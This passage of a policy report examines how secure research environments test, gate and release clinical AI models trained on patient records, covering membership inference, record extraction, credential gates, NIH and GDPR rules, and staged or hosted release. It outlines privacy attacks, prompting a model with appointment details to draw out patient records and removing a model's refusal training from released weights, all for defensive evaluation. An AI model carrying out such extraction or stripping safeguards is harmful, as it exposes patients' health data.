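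Output checkers then handle disclosure control. Eastern England assigns the request to a specific member of its data team and requires a second review. At HIC, a technical expert attacks the model with full access to its weights and reports numerical estimates of the risk. This is a tougher test than sending queries, and it is appropriate because whoever receives the weights will have the same access.

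Release is the last phase. Eastern England's checkers can let the model out, send it back for revision or decide the risk is too high. A team asked to revise might simplify the model or train it with differential privacy, then resubmit it. HIC also reserves the right to refuse. For models that store records, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), a poster on RELEASE-AI, suggests either anonymising the training data or letting trusted users query the model without receiving it.

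It isn't always clear who makes the final decision. At Eastern England, the data controllers, who are legally responsible for the records, have delegated access decisions to Cambridge University Hospitals. GRAIMATTER recommended that the data controller approve the methods a TRE uses to check models. But a controller who approves a method may not be able to judge the results, and then has to trust whoever ran the attack.

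### What SACRO-ML measures

Eastern England runs its tests with SACRO-ML, a free software package. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the package under its earlier name, AI-SDC. The developers released version 2.0.1 in September 2026.

The package's SafeModel component assesses risk before training. For example, a decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, and the researcher sets the minimum number of patients at the end of each branch. If that minimum is one, a branch can single out one patient, much like a table cell with a count of one. A warning before training takes almost no effort to produce and can prevent weeks of computing from being wasted on a model that later fails its test.

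The other part attacks the finished model. The package's documentation, *SACRO-ML*, lists the likelihood-ratio attack and gives an example with 100 reference models. A version that needs less computation uses quantile regression to learn how confident the model usually is about patients outside the training data, then flags records on which the model is unusually confident. Another attack tests whether a missing fact about a patient, such as whether they smoke, can be inferred from the model and the rest of their record. The package also calculates quick measures from the model's structure, so staff can spot an obviously risky model before running the computationally intensive attacks. Checkers receive the results as a readable report. The tools described in *SACRO* (2023) also gave them a recommendation.

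All these attacks are designed for classification models, which sort cases into categories such as "will return" and "won't return". The readmission model is one of these, but the language model that drafts discharge summaries isn't. To test the language model, checkers would have to design their own prompts, for instance using the appointment details from Ronaghi and colleagues' work. The package is therefore least suited to the models from which researchers have extracted the longest stretches of patients' records.

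### What the public, researchers and data owners wanted

GRAIMATTER's recommendations came mostly from specialists, though members of the public contributed through five workshops. Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers access to data from dementia studies, later asked separate groups of public members, researchers and data owners for their views. Its *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* (2024) describes the work, and Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues report the full results in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI in Sensitive Healthcare Data*.

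In the public workshop, 82% of participants were happy for researchers to train AI on their data inside a TRE, but only 12% were happy for them to do so outside one. These percentages are consistent with a group of just 17 people, so they are weak evidence of wider public opinion. Participants also objected to one-off consent, because some people had agreed to share their data before AI was a concern. They wanted to hear how researchers were using the data and to help decide which models to build.

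Most researchers did not feel comfortable using privacy techniques, and only 41% said they had already known about the risks, even though the workshop's subject had probably attracted people who knew more than most. Several worried about the cost of extra computing and about making their models useless. To test how justified the second worry was, Hotchkiss and colleagues trained three models with and without differential privacy and ran membership inference on each.

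| Model | Performance without and with protection | Attack score without and with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.57 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.80, 0.735 | 0.52, 0.49 |

Performance here is the F1 score, which combines how many of the cases a model finds with how often its positive predictions are right. The attack score appears to be an AUC, so 0.5 would mean the attack did no better than guessing. Differential privacy protected the support vector machine but ruined its predictions. The random forest lost some performance and gained almost no privacy. A TRE therefore has to check the strength of the guarantee and test the resulting model, rather than approve it just because its makers used differential privacy.

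Data owners, the organisations that supply the records, mostly felt unequipped to assess AI projects and looked to the TRE for guidance. They ranked simulated attacks as the most important factor in a release decision and licences as the least important. Of six protective techniques, homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data) gave them the most confidence, followed by synthetic data. Differential privacy ranked fifth.

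This ranking is a poor guide to safety. Hotchkiss and colleagues point out that encrypting the queries to a model still leaves the model open to attack, and GRAIMATTER would treat synthetic data as personal data. Some owners, probably wisely, declined to rank the techniques because they felt they didn't know enough.

Hotchkiss and colleagues made nine recommendations. They proposed training and accreditation for researchers, privacy tools that are easier to use, and a panel of a member of the public, an AI expert and a clinician to advise the data owner. Staff would attack every model before it left the secure environment and score it on a risk index. The project team would complete a risk form before the project and again at the end, when staff would add the attack results. Agreements or licences would govern the model's use.

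The remaining two recommendations were meant to make release less common. Researchers usually want a model outside the TRE so that others can check their work, so they can train or test it on more data, or so doctors can use it. Hotchkiss and colleagues argue that none of these requires release. A TRE could keep models in a library that other researchers apply to use, connect with other secure environments for further training, and host finished models for clinics to query. The readmission team could then test its model on other hospitals' patients without releasing it, provided those hospitals had secure environments that could connect to this one.

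### What a pass can miss

A good average score can hide patients at high risk, as Knolle and colleagues showed. Suppose the readmission model has 100,000 training patients, and an attack recognises 100 of them with certainty but can only guess about the rest. Its AUC would be

0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005

which no checker could tell apart from chance. The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate is more revealing. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, this attack would catch 0.11% of members, eleven times as many as guessing would. To measure that, however, the TRE would need to have held back tens of thousands of patients, because 0.01% of 10,000 people is one person. HIC uses worst-case results to quantify the risk, which is sensible, but the average of the worst attack can still hide the worst-affected patient.

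Somebody also has to decide what score is good enough. HIC's guidance sets no pass mark. It says staff assess how likely a model is to contain individual-level data, instead of looking for definite proof as they would with a table. The same score is more worrying for an HIV clinic's model, where being in the training data alone reveals a diagnosis, than for the readmission model. Crespi-Boixader and colleagues allow for this by sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe the resulting leak could be.

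Hotchkiss and colleagues' risk index adds up scores for the type of model, the data, the protective technique, the place of release and any attack tests the model failed. In their worked example, a decision tree trained on genomic, questionnaire and brain-scan data scores 306, which counts as medium risk, when it goes to a university server after failing a membership inference test. Because the scores are added together, a safe destination can make up for a failed test, which may be reasonable if the university is trustworthy. But the scores come from workshop participants' rankings, not measured leaks, and those participants included data owners who doubted their own expertise.

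Testing large models takes a lot of time. VISTA, a pilot of SACRO-ML in Eastern England, ran into long runtimes, complex set-up and little information on tests' progress, according to slides from DARE UK (2026). Clarke and colleagues, reporting on the same pilot, concluded that the checks could fit into real research without disrupting analysis. These findings can both be true if the slow tests begin after the analysis is finished, though the researchers still have to wait for their model.

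The likelihood-ratio attack scales especially badly. If a model takes a week to train, training 100 reference models one after another takes almost two years. Some attacks need less computation, and another DARE UK project is adapting national supercomputers for TRE work, including SACRO-ML. GRAIMATTER suggested that TREs charge researchers for the tests, while DARE UK says that TREs need more funding to move the newer tools from pilots into everyday use.

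Test results also apply only to the version that staff tested. If a company trains the released readmission model further on its own patients' data, no output checker will have seen the new version. It may reveal information about the company's patients, and it may still reveal information about the hospital's, since memorised passages can survive further training. HIC requires a model that moves between projects within its environment to go through the output check again. After release, the TRE can only forbid further training in the licence or ask the company to submit new versions for testing. GRAIMATTER recommended storing a copy of the software that produced each approved model, which would help an auditor reproduce that model but not find out what others have made from it.

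### Which models TREs have released or refused

Some TREs avoid these problems by refusing to release any model. UK LLC (2025), a TRE for data from long-running population studies, does not let researchers take out any AI model, whatever its type or purpose, because the weights might contain participants' data. Researchers may bring models in and use them there. The policy also blocks simple models that would probably pass a test. It is under review.

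Eastern England decides case by case, but says it will strongly challenge any request to take out files that staff can't read. Its policy for such files is still developing. In July it gave itself one point for this policy, and its highest score on other items was two.

There seems to be no public list of the models that TREs have released or refused. DARE UK's *VISTA* reports that Eastern England's pilot "safely trained and exported outputs from" AI models, but it doesn't give a number or mention any refusals. The outputs may have been predictions or graphs, not weights. TREs do receive requests to release models. DARE UK's *Evaluation of Automated Output Checking and Artificial Intelligence AI Model Risk Assessment* (2023) mentions rising numbers of "referrals" from TREs with models to assess.

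A list would not be hard to produce, since Eastern England already publishes a register of its projects and the pilot's toolkit includes a registry for approved models. Until TREs publish their decisions, outsiders can't tell how often the tests block dangerous models or harmless ones, or which released models to watch for leaks.

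## Deciding who may obtain the model

After the output check, the hospital has to decide who may have the model's weights. It could give them to anyone who fills in a form, check that applicants have suitable training, or judge each applicant's plans before agreeing. Stricter requirements exclude more people who would do harm, but also more who would do useful research.

### A recorded click

The weakest gate in common use is a web form. Apertus 1.5, a pair of language models from a project led by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, has one on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. According to *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the form records a user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the developers send updates to people who run the models.

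A form like this sets out the rules for users and gives the developers a list of people to contact, but it can't stop anyone who is willing to tick a box. If somebody found a prompt that made the model print a stranger's address, the developers could ask everyone on the list to block that prompt. They couldn't make anyone comply, though, and the list would be incomplete. The models' Apache 2.0 licence lets users pass copies on, so some people may have a copy without having seen the form.

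Xu and colleagues protect privacy in other ways. They trained Apertus 1.5 only on openly available data, and for the earlier version the project removed personal details and suppressed word-for-word memorisation. They also assume that anyone with the weights can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, so they tested versions without the refusals. The hospital should likewise assume that if it trained its language model to refuse questions about named patients, a user with the weights could remove that behaviour. If access required only a web form, a patient's relative could download the model and prompt it with details from an appointment reminder.

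### A certificate and a signature

PhysioNet, an archive of health data, checks people before letting them download certain models. In *Clinical-T5*, Lehman and Johnson (2023) describe four language models they trained on MIMIC, a large collection of de-identified hospital records. To obtain the weights, a person must become a credentialed PhysioNet user, complete a course on research with human data and sign a data use agreement.

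Lehman and Johnson chose this gate as a precaution against leakage. They report no leak from the Clinical-T5 models, and Lehman's earlier attack on BERT had failed. But they cite a study of GPT-2 in which the version with 1.5 billion weights memorised sensitive information, the version with about 350 million leaked some, and the version with 110 million leaked very little. The Clinical-T5 models have 220 million or 770 million weights.

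PhysioNet asks users to sign an agreement with ten terms. Users promise to keep the data secure, to use it only for lawful scientific research, and not to share access with anyone or try to identify any person or institution. If they publish results openly, they must also publish their code. Their obligations continue after the agreement ends. They need to state only a general purpose.

PhysioNet wrote these terms for datasets, and none of them mentions trained models, so some are hard to apply to Clinical-T5. A user who finds information that might identify a patient has to report its location. In a dataset that would be a particular record, but a model has no such place, so the user would presumably have to report the prompt that produced the text. A privacy researcher who attacks the model to see what it leaks might also break the promise not to try to identify anyone, even though such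 attacks are the main way to discover the risk.

Stanford University uses a similar gate for CLMBR and MOTOR, two models that learned from patients' coded records. Like Apertus, the models are on Hugging Face, but applicants have to do more than click. According to CLMBR's page, they must share contact details, accept the licence of a Stanford dataset called EHRSHOT and supply a verification link for a certificate from the same course that PhysioNet requires. The link lets Stanford check the certificate at its source instead of trusting an uploaded file. The terms on MOTOR's page are nearly identical.

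Applicants for either model also agree not to use it for "experiments that cause harm to human subjects". This wording doesn't cover an insurer that used a model to guess which customers have a hidden illness, because the insurer would harm them without running an experiment. Any protection against that has to come from the licence.

A certificate check would keep out most people who might attack the hospital's language model on impulse, such as a patient's relative who has an appointment reminder. It would also link each copy to a named person who has learned the rules and could lose a research career by breaking them. However, a billing clerk at a teaching hospital might be able to take the same course, and a certificate is not evidence of its holder's intentions.

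### Approval by a committee

Suppose two companies ask for a model trained on the records of the HIV clinic. One wants to help clinics notice when patients are likely to stop treatment, and the other wants to screen job applicants. If both employ people with the right certificate, both could pass a check on staff training, although the screening company would have to lie about its purpose or break its agreement later. An access committee can ask each company for a detailed plan and refuse the screening company.

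NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) describes such a gate in detail, for people who need controlled data to build tools or run repositories. The lead developer writes a statement of the planned use. The developer's institution certifies that the statement is truthful and that the developer is in good standing and is not a student, trainee or postdoctoral fellow. An NIH committee then decides. Approval lasts two years, after which the developer must report on the work and either apply again or close the project and destroy every copy.

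Any new use has to go back to the committee, and a developer who wants to do research with the data has to apply to a different committee. UK Biobank, a large British research database, also reviews projects before it releases data under a contract.

Under the NIH terms, developers and their institutions also agree that they know of no significant potential for harm to participants, their families, groups and populations, or to US national security. PhysioNet's ten terms include no comparable statement about groups. But the NIH assurance comes from the applicant, who may not realise that a model could stigmatise a small community near one hospital. The committee also relies largely on what the applicant has written. It can refuse a bad plan, but it can't see whether an applicant with a good plan later does something else.

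Patients have little part in these decisions. Under standards issued in September 2025 (NIH, 2025), a repository falls within NIH's controlled-access system if, among other things, federal employees review requests and authorise access, or it works with an access system where they do. People therefore gain no authority to approve requests by having their genomes in the repository. Applicants for any of these models also do not have to show that those people would benefit, a condition that some communities write into licences for their own data.

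### Models that inherit the gate of their data

Clinical-T5 has the same access requirements as the hospital notes it was trained on, and the Stanford models are released under a dataset licence. In both cases the developers chose to treat a model like data. In March 2025, NIH made a similar approach compulsory for generative models, which produce new text, images or sequences, if researchers train them on controlled genomic data.

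The rule builds on an existing contract, in which researchers who want controlled genomic data promise not to share the data, or "data derivatives" made from it, with anyone not named in their application unless NIH approves in writing. They also promise to destroy both at the end of the project. NIH classed generative models and their weights as data derivatives, so the same promises apply to them. Researchers also break the contract if they paste controlled data into a public chatbot.

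A laboratory that trained a DNA model on 20,000 controlled genomes could therefore share the weights with an approved collaborator but not post them online with its paper or send them to a journal reviewer who lacks approval. If it had used five controlled datasets, its collaborators would presumably need approval for all five.

The reasoning is sound. If an attacker can recover long training sequences from a DNA model, as researchers did with Evo 2, giving someone the weights may amount to giving them genomes without any committee's approval. Inheritance prevents this even if nobody has measured how much the model leaks, which is useful because the available tests are poor at measuring leakage from generative models.

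The disadvantage is that good privacy engineering does not loosen the restrictions. If the laboratory trained its model with differential privacy at ε = 1, membership inference would be nearly useless, but the laboratory would face the same restrictions as one that took no precautions. It would then have little reason to accept the loss of accuracy that differential privacy causes.

The March notice also names only generative models. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training records, so the ordinary ban on passing on data would cover it. A neural network that classifies patients is a less clear case. It generates nothing and its file contains no records, yet Knolle and colleagues could recognise some patients in the training data of such models almost every time. Whether its weights are a data derivative depends on how NIH interprets the general definition.

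### A temporary pause that has lasted

NIH described the restrictions as a temporary pause in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), issued two months after the notice. It gave the risk of memorisation and leakage as its reason. It asked the public how large that risk is with genomic data, which privacy techniques reduce it and what else might help. It also promised guidance on how researchers could keep and share such models.

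Comments closed in July 2025, and NIH has published them in its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*. NIH does not seem to have issued the guidance yet. *Data Sharing in Digital Age* (Boja, 2026), a March presentation from NIH's National Cancer Institute, still listed the restrictions as current. One slide labelled the topic of generative models trained on controlled genomes "pre-decisional", a term US officials use for matters they have not settled.

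NIH (2025) published a broader draft policy in December that would require controlled access for 11 types of data from NIH-funded research on people. Institutions could share such data openly only if the participants had explicitly agreed to it and a review found very little risk, or if federal law or an international agreement required or allowed it. Data that researchers had shared before the policy took effect would not have to move to controlled access.

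A controlled-access repository would have to review requests in advance, confirm each requester's identity, restrict access from certain countries and meet a security standard. Registration alone would not be enough, so a web form like the one for Apertus would not qualify. It is less clear whether a certificate gate would qualify. PhysioNet's agreement is binding, which makes it much stricter than registration, but a repository that approves a person and then asks only for a general purpose might have to argue that this counts as reviewing a request.

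None of the 11 types is a trained model. The draft applies to research that derives data from human data, and NIH could decide that weights are derived data, but the list doesn't make clear whether they are. The types also fit some sensitive data badly. NIH's definition of biometric identifiers covers voice prints enrolled in a system for recognising people, so ordinary recordings of a minority's speech would probably not qualify. The institution holding them would have to judge for itself whether releasing them could harm the group.

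The draft comes closest to addressing models in a passage on imputation servers, which fill in missing parts of a user's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel of other people's genomes. NIH does not let researchers build their own panels or servers from controlled data. It asked for comments on allowing servers that resist known attacks and run in a secure environment, provided NIH or another federal agency funds or operates them. An imputation server is similar to a hosted model because outsiders can use information derived from controlled genomes without receiving the underlying files. If NIH allows these servers, refusing to allow hosted models will be harder to justify.

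The public had until 18 March 2026 to comment on the draft. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries as late as 16 November 2026, lists the draft as a proposal that NIH is still considering. It includes no current or expected replacement for the restrictions on generative models. The "temporary" pause therefore appears to have lasted 20 months, and the December draft is not yet binding.

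### Whether a model is personal data

In the European Union, the rules for sharing a model depend on whether the model is personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. If the hospital's model is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis under the GDPR to give anyone the weights, each recipient takes on legal duties, and patients may be able to demand that their data be erased. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it and would not prevent the hospital from putting the weights online.

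Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights represent statistical relationships between fragments of words, not records about people. On this view, the GDPR still applies to what users type in and what the model produces, but keeping the weights is not a use of personal data. The experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues makes this view hard to accept for clinical models. If a few appointment details can make a model reproduce long passages of a patient's record, the form in which the weights hold those passages matters little to the patient.

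The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, took a stricter position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It said regulators cannot assume a model is anonymous and must judge each case separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, as is the likelihood of a user obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

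The Board suggested evidence an owner could offer, such as the steps taken to remove personal data before training, the use of differential privacy, and results from membership inference and extraction attacks. If the documents don't support the claim of anonymity, a regulator can find that the owner has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. An average attack score close to chance would probably not be enough, because anonymity must hold for each person whose data went into the model.

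Access restrictions matter to this test because the Board accepted that regulators may expect different levels of testing for a model that anyone can download and one that only an organisation's employees can use. The hospital's model might therefore qualify as anonymous while three partner hospitals hold it under contract, but not if it were posted on a public website. It could also lose that status if a single copy leaked, because attackers whom the contracts had kept out could then reach it.

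In its opinion, the Board did not analyse the GDPR's special rules for sensitive categories such as health and genetic data. A hospital can use the opinion to work out whether its model is anonymous, but will find little guidance there on when it may train on patients' records.

Later developments have favoured a narrower idea of personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU agency had sent people's comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte under code numbers instead of names. The court held that such data can be personal for the sender without being personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. By analogy, the hospital's model might be personal data at the hospital, which has the original records, but not at a university that has only the weights. This argument would fail if the university could extract a passage that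 identified a patient.

Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026 the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the wording went beyond the court's ruling and would significantly narrow the law's protection.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, combines this legal test with case-by-case approval. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply to national health data access bodies to use many kinds of health records, with genomic data to follow in 2031. They may apply to train algorithms, but may not use the data to make decisions that harm people, such as refusing them insurance. Permit holders will work in a secure environment and may take out only results that are not personal data.

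A team that wants to export its model will therefore have to show that the weights are anonymous, and the attacks that output checkers already run could supply much of the evidence. This gives developers a better reason to protect privacy than NIH's rule does. A European team that trained with strong differential privacy could try to prove its model anonymous and publish it, while an American team using NIH's controlled genomes could not publish its weights however little they leaked. But the European approach depends on current attacks being a good indication of what future ones can extract. If someone finds a better attack after publication, the model may turn out to have been personal data, and nobody will be able to withdraw the copies.

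### Access from abroad

Some recent access rules are meant to protect data from foreign governments as well as from careless or dishonest users. In the UK, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (July 2026) is guidance for organisations that hold human genomic data and receive government funding. It covers how to decide on requests, which existing cyber security and staff requirements apply, and what to consider when a request comes from outside the UK. Holders have to consider where an applicant is based, but can still judge each application individually.

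The US rules are less flexible. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access data. That September it issued repository standards that carry out an executive order and a Justice Department regulation on the same subject. Standard procedures for access requests took effect in November 2025, and security requirements in February 2026. A repository that can't meet the standards may move its data to one that can.

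Excluding whole countries is easy to enforce at the application stage and may well make large-scale collection by a hostile state harder. It does little to protect patients from an employer, insurer or relative, who usually lives in the same country. It also shuts out careful researchers because of where they work. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, warned NIH that limits on international platforms and partners could hold back genomic research.

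### Objections to NIH's approach

The heaviest burden on laboratories may be NIST SP 800-171, the security standard for people who receive the data. It sets requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses to the December draft, and the first two are complaints about this standard. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, writes that scientists with fewer resources can't readily meet it, so in practice it prevents data sharing. Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, who helps lead several long-running studies whose data thousands of researchers use each year, argues that the government wrote the standard for information that could affect national security, while most of NIH's controlled datasets are already de-identified.

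AMIA made a similar point in its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026). It expects community organisations and new research programmes to struggle most, and doubts that requirements covering only NIH-funded data will do much for privacy or national security. NIH has defended applying equally strict requirements to every user and institution as a way to protect participants' trust.

Equal requirements make sense because a thief can choose which institution to attack, and one badly protected copy of a dataset or model can undo the precautions of all the others. The same risk is a reason to make fewer copies. If NIH paid for secure platforms, a small college could analyse the data there without needing an expensive system of its own. AMIA asked for lasting funding for repositories, their staff and access reviews. It also asked NIH to assess approval times, paperwork and access fees.

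AMIA's first recommendation was that NIH stop setting rules by type of data alone. It argued that the risk of someone identifying a person depends on which other data they can link to the record, how good their methods are and what safeguards apply. The argument is even stronger for models. EHRMamba2 leaked far less in tests than the model Li and colleagues trained on Yale inpatient records, but a gate based only on the type of data would restrict both equally, because both were trained on personal health data.

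The best defence of a rule based on type is that people can apply it without knowing how to measure risk. That would suit data owners like those in Hotchkiss and colleagues' workshops, who mostly doubted their own expertise. NIH's draft also leaves some room for judgement, since NIH suggested it might exempt some low-risk material, such as genomic summary results. For models, NIH could set the initial restrictions by type and relax them if the risk proved low. A new model would begin with the same access restrictions as its training data, and its developers could apply for looser ones if it withstood attacks by an independent team.

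The restrictions on generative models also make research harder to reproduce. Suppose a team publishes a paper about a DNA model and closes its project a year later. Other researchers with approval for the same genomes can train a new version from the published code, but training usually involves random choices, so the new weights will differ. Nobody can check a surprising result against the original model. NIH allows researchers to renew a project to keep using a model, but this helps only while the original team keeps renewing. AMIA asked NIH to support reproducible AI explicitly and to clarify whether its policy would be satisfied by secure platforms and by federated analysis, in which researchers send their computations to the data.

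Deleting a model gives some privacy protection, since a forgotten copy on an old server is easy to steal. A repository could get much the same protection by storing the finished model with its training data and applying the same access conditions to both. PhysioNet already does this with Clinical-T5, so any credentialed researcher who signs the agreement can check results on the original weights.

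## Releasing in stages, or offering queries instead of weights

The hospital can give access to a few users first and add more later. It can also let people query the model without giving them the weights. Both methods come from developers of general-purpose models, who worried mostly about what strangers would do with a model, not about the people in its training data.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. So it released four versions from smallest to largest, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The version with 124 million weights came out in February, the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million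 in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November.

Between releases, four outside research groups studied the model under a legal agreement, through a secure interface, or both. One looked at how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and another at how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate groups. On the forums, it found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear case of anyone carrying one out. The people involved seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues gave the lack of misuse as one reason for releasing the larger versions, but warned that states and skilled criminals are hard to observe.

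By then, withholding the largest version achieved less than it had in February. Students at two universities had independently reproduced GPT-2, and one group had published a similar model. This is less of a risk for a hospital, because outsiders can't reproduce its model without the patients' notes.

Another difference is that OpenAI offered the public a larger model at each step, whereas the hospital would offer the same model to more people. The hospital would learn little about a large model's leakage by starting with a small version, since larger models can expose far more patients.

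### From staged release to structured access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a six-level scale. At one end, nobody outside the developer can use the model, and at the other, anyone can download it along with its training data and code. In between are staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API (a connection that lets other software send queries), and downloadable weights. A developer can restrict any of the middle options to selected people. Solaiman considered these restrictions unreliable for downloads, because researchers share files with colleagues without the developer's knowledge, but thought they still made sharing harder.

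In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for hosting models on the grounds that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Releasing the weights gives people both, while hosting lets them use the model without getting a copy.

Shevlane argues that releasing part of the information rarely works as a compromise. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produces its replies, because many of the replies were offensive. Users either couldn't get any text out of it or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot. A controlled service can restrict particular uses, but the restrictions last only if users can't alter or rebuild the model, so the developer has to control modification and reproduction too.

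### Four stages for the hospital's model

Solaiman found no standard time frame for staged release. For the hospital's language model, evidence is a better trigger than a date. One workable set of conditions would be:

| Stage | Who has access | What the hospital must show before the next stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secure environment | The hospital's own team, inside the TRE | Appointment details draw out no sensitive passage about any patient, and the draft summaries are useful | The data controller, advised by output checkers |
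| 2. Partners | Three partner hospitals, sending queries | Staff notice test attacks hidden among ordinary queries, and reviewers find no stigmatising pattern in the drafts | The access committee, with patient members |
| 3. Credentialed researchers | People with a training certificate and a signed agreement, still sending queries | Independent teams with full access to the weights can't extract records or reliably recognise any patient | An independent board, with the data controller's consent |
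| 4. Public | Anyone, by download | There is no next stage | Nobody can reverse this step |

The first condition requires testing the model with an actual attack because reassuring accuracy figures don't rule out a privacy leak. According to *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), a model can reveal who was in its training data even without measurable overfitting.

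The hospital should run the test with every patient's appointment details, since it has them all. If it tries only 300 randomly chosen patients and finds no leak, it can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below about 1% (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). That could still mean 1,000 of its 100,000 patients.

An independent board is useful at the last step because the team that built the model will usually want to publish it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, a choice OpenAI made itself for GPT-2. With such a board, auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

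Researchers get the weights only when everyone does, because a contract can't recover a leaked copy. If independent teams find a serious leak in stage 3, the hospital can return to stage 1 without having to trace any copies. It could also decide never to reach stage 4, which may well be the right decision for a model trained on psychiatric notes.

Some data holders do not move past the first stage. UK LLC already barred researchers from taking models out of its TRE, and its May 2026 policy also bars them from bringing in pre-trained models, which they could previously ask to do (UK LLC, 2026). UK LLC expects to relax the ban on bringing models in as understanding of the risks improves, but it sets no criteria for letting models out.

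### What waiting can teach

OpenAI could learn something about misuse by watching forums because spam and fake news need an audience. Data theft can also become visible, as when people exported UK Biobank participants' records without permission and offered them for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace (UK Biobank, 2026). Membership inference can go unnoticed because it needs no audience. An insurer that used a model to learn that an applicant had attended an HIV clinic could turn the applicant down, and neither the applicant nor the hospital would know why.

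The more likely the hospital would have been to hear of an attack, the more a year without reports should reassure it. Suppose it starts with a 20% suspicion that somebody has extracted a patient's record. If 90% of such attacks would come to light, a year without reports lowers the suspicion to about 2%. If only 5% would come to light, the suspicion is still about 19%. The second case is much more realistic for membership inference, so an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety.

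Waiting helps more if the hospital uses the time to look for problems. Doctors at the partner hospitals read the draft summaries, so they could notice if the model suggested alcohol problems for patients from the small community nearby. The hospital could also add notes about a few invented patients to the training data, then search the model's answers for their details.

Attacks also improve over time. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that researchers showed in 2022 that the standard membership test substantially underestimated leakage. A hospital that had published its weights in 2021 after its model passed that test could not have withdrawn them, whereas one that was still only answering queries could have retested the model and switched it off.

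### What hosting prevents

When the hospital hosts its model, it can record who asked what, limit the number of queries, give less detailed answers, and close an account or the whole service. Users can't copy the weights or train them further in secret. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can replace the model for everyone at once.

Hosting works only while the weights stay on the host's computers. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

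Less detailed answers make membership inference harder. In the earlier chest X-ray example, models trained with the patient's image gave the diagnosis a probability of about 97%, and models trained without it gave about 88%. If the service reported only "likely" for anything above 80%, the attacker would see the same answer in both cases. The attacker could still recover some of the difference by sending many slightly altered copies of the X-ray and noting when the answer changed, so the hospital would also need to limit the number of queries.

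A query limit slows down someone who wants information about every patient, but it does much less against someone interested in one person. At 100 queries a day, an attacker would need almost three years to ask about all 100,000 patients. A relative with an appointment reminder might need only one query, because Ronaghi and colleagues used such details to extract passages and needed only the model's generated text, which a hosted service would also provide. Hosting alone would not make that model safe. The hospital would also have to block queries about named people or train a model that memorises less.

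A targeted attack can also go unnoticed in the logs. An attacker trying to find out whether a person's data was used in training trains the reference models on other computers, so the host might see only one ordinary request to read one X-ray. Logs are more useful for detecting bulk attacks, such as an account that asks about hundreds of people. They are also sensitive data themselves, since they contain whatever users typed about their own patients.

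Some models leak little even to someone who can see more than a hosted service would show. EHRMamba2 withstood its membership test even though Tonekaboni and colleagues could read the model's numerical scores across 1,024 tokens of a patient's history. Hosting such a model is mainly a precaution against future attacks and unapproved uses.

Users of a hosted model depend on its host. After the Xianyu listings, UK Biobank temporarily suspended all access to its research platform, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. Suspending access to stop an attacker can also shut out thousands of careful researchers. The host also pays for the computers and decides which experiments users may run. In response to worries about concentrated power, Shevlane suggests that outside bodies could make the access decisions, and that hosts could let researchers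 study a model's inner workings without giving them a copy.

### Delphi-2M and Curiosity

Two recent models of patients' medical histories show how developers use these options. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict when a person will develop any of more than 1,000 diseases (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*).

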